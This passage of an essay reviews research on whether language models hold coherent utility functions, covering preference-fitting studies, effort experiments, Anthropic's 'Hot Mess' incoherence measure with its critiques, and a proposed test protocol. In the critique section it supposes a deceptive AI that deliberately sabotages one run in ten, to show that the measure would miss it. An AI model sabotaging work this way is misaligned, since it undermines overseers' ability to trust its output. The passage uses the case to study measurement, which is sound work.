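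The mixture doesn't explain every violation. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, it settled on one ranking even though the models had violated the condition. The test also assumes that errors are equally variable for every item. Mazeika and colleagues let each outcome have its own variance, and their formula can violate strong stochastic transitivity, as in the example of the car with the large variance. But it can't produce a cycle of majority choices, and Chawla and colleagues report one in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

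If the model's answers come from a mixture of rankings, a single fitted utility function describes an average over many answers. A user who asks once gets an answer from one of the rankings, which may be quite different from the average.

### Whether the ranking affects what a model does

Mazeika and colleagues mostly collected stated preferences, and the answers had no consequences for anyone. They note that a model whose choices put a higher value on people from one country may deny this if asked directly. The choices and the denial are both only text, so we need other evidence to tell which one predicts what the model would do.

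They also looked inside the models and found that simple formulas could predict an outcome's utility from the network's activity, though this doesn't show that the network uses that utility to choose. In another experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. On open-ended questions, the model named the option with its highest utility 36.6% of the time before the training and 30% afterwards. The training changed the model's ranking of outcomes, but in this small model the ranking was a poor guide to open-ended answers even before the training.

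Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They first fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or bottom third of that model's ranking. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcomes had been promised.

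| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won, ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| A plea to try hard instead of no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The first result, from 8,400 pairs of entries, is no better than chance. The second shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognise it. The last shows that the models reacted to at least some consequences, although Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid.

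So a ranking that predicts choices very well may have no noticeable effect on effort. This doesn't prove that the models have no utility function. A model might not believe in the sponsor, or its utility might depend on its own conduct as well as on results. In that case, it could rank the outcomes sincerely and still put the same effort into every essay because it cares about writing well. But anyone who infers from the exchange rates that a model would act to save one group of people over another needs more evidence than the ranking.

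In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) compared 15 sets of economic choice tasks with behaviour in three games. The games involved contributing to a public good, preventing a shared loss and using a shared resource. The researchers assumed that a player's utility is proportional to

m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE,

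where X is the player's own payoff, Y is the partner's and E is the effect on the environment. The weights m, q and e apply to money, inequality and the environment, and a is altruism. Abels and colleagues estimated these weights together with the player's tendency to make mistakes, such as failing to plan ahead, so that they wouldn't mistake a blunder for a preference.

In the choice tasks, all three models gave their partner's payoff about as much weight as their own, so a was near 0.5, but in the games it was near 0. Suppose that contributing a token returns 0.4 to the player, for a net loss of 0.6, and gives 0.8 to the partner, and ignore inequality and the environment. If a is 0.5, contributing is worth 0.5 × (−0.6) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1 per token, so the player should contribute everything. If a is 0, it is worth −0.6, so the player should keep everything. Even in the final round, when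 they had no later rounds to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than expected from the choice tasks.

Choices were more consistent across the games. Utilities and error rates fitted to one game generally predicted the choices in another at least as accurately as a benchmark that used the model's instructions and assumed perfect play. This is the best evidence in these studies that fitted preferences can carry over to new situations, though the partners followed fixed rules and the payoffs were tokens in a written game.

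Abels and colleagues also gave the models written personas. Models told to care only about themselves showed an average altruism of 0.05 in the games, and models told to care only about their partner showed 0.93. A short instruction can therefore reverse much of a fitted utility function, so anyone who claims that a language model has a certain utility function has to state the instructions it was given.

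### Why a "hot mess" is something else

A paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme uses the word "incoherence" for a different quantity. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing unpredictable things. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ when the model repeats the task. Incoherence is variance divided by error. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 14 has a bias of 4, no variance and an incoherence of 0. A model that outputs 9 half the time and 11 half the time has no bias, a variance of 1 and an incoherence of 1.

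The idea comes from a 2023 essay by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a member of the team. He asked experts to rank animals, people, machines and organisations by intelligence and, separately, by coherence. They judged the smarter ones to be less coherent. The newer paper measures models directly, on multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and safety tests. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy tasks, but not on hard ones. Hägele and colleagues suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a hidden goal, and give the example of an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

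Variance concerns whether a model repeats itself on the same task. VNM coherence concerns whether its choices between different options fit together, so none of this measures it. A model that always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no variance, even though its preferences are circular, while an expected-utility maximiser that tosses a coin between equally good options has some. Variance doesn't measure goal-directedness either. A broken program that always prints the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0, although it isn't pursuing any goal.

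When Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper appeared, the main criticism concerned its definition of incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this definition is uninteresting and that the paper switches between it and the ordinary meaning of the word. Incoherence as defined can rise even while a model becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 16 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 1, incoherence rises from 20% to 50%. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models tested, and *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure mixes several kinds of failure.

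In the comments on the first of these criticisms, a member of the team agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The team also revised its blog post. Another reply argued that developers try to reduce total error, not variance in particular, so it is worth knowing what the remaining errors look like. That is a fair reason to do the study. The same reply argued that a deceptive AI would show up as bias, because it would consistently produce the wrong result. But suppose an AI deliberately sabotages one run in ten, and we score sabotage as 1 and good work as 0. Its bias² is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09, so the measure would class 90% of its error as incoherent.

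### A test protocol

A better test of whether a model has a utility function would combine the strengths of these studies.

1. **Fix the outcomes.** Before asking anything, list the outcomes, state which differences between them count and say which answers would refute the claim. Include outcomes of similar value, where cycles are most likely, and the Allais pairs. Keep the model's instructions the same, or report results for each set of instructions separately.

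2. **Allow "no preference".** Give the model this answer as a third option, and tell it that a coin toss will then decide. Put the same pairs to it as forced choices too, to see how often a confident choice conceals a lack of preference.

3. **Sweeten the options.** When the model has no preference, improve one side slightly and ask again. With the car and the money, the possible results are as follows.

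| The model's preferences | Car or $3,000? | $3,010 or $3,000? | Car or $3,010? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent between the car and $3,000 | No preference | $3,010 | $3,010 |
| A preferential gap | No preference | $3,010 | No preference |
| Doesn't respond to a $10 difference | No preference | No preference | No preference |

The tester can then raise the sum until the model chooses the money, and lower it until the model chooses the car. If the model has no preference between the car and any sum from $1,500 to $8,000, but always prefers the larger of two sums that differ by $10, a gap in its preferences is much more likely than indifference.

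4. **Vary the wording, then the kind of question.** Change the order, labels and language first. After that, ask for prices as well as choices, and check that the amounts add up.

5. **Use real consequences.** Let the answer decide something that will actually happen, such as which task the model does next or which charity receives $10, and make sure the model has good reason to believe it. Then attach a cost, such as extra work, to the option it says it prefers. A tester could also try a money pump, which is the most direct test of the coherence argument and which none of the studies above used.

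6. **Compare rival models of the choices.** One utility function should compete with a habit of picking the first option, a rule based on a few words in the text, several rankings drawn at random, and a set of utility functions that leaves gaps. Fit all of them to some of the answers and score them on a kind of decision that the fitting didn't include. Zhou and Ackerman's utilities predicted 94% of new choices between pairs and almost nothing about effort, so success on more questions of the same kind isn't enough.
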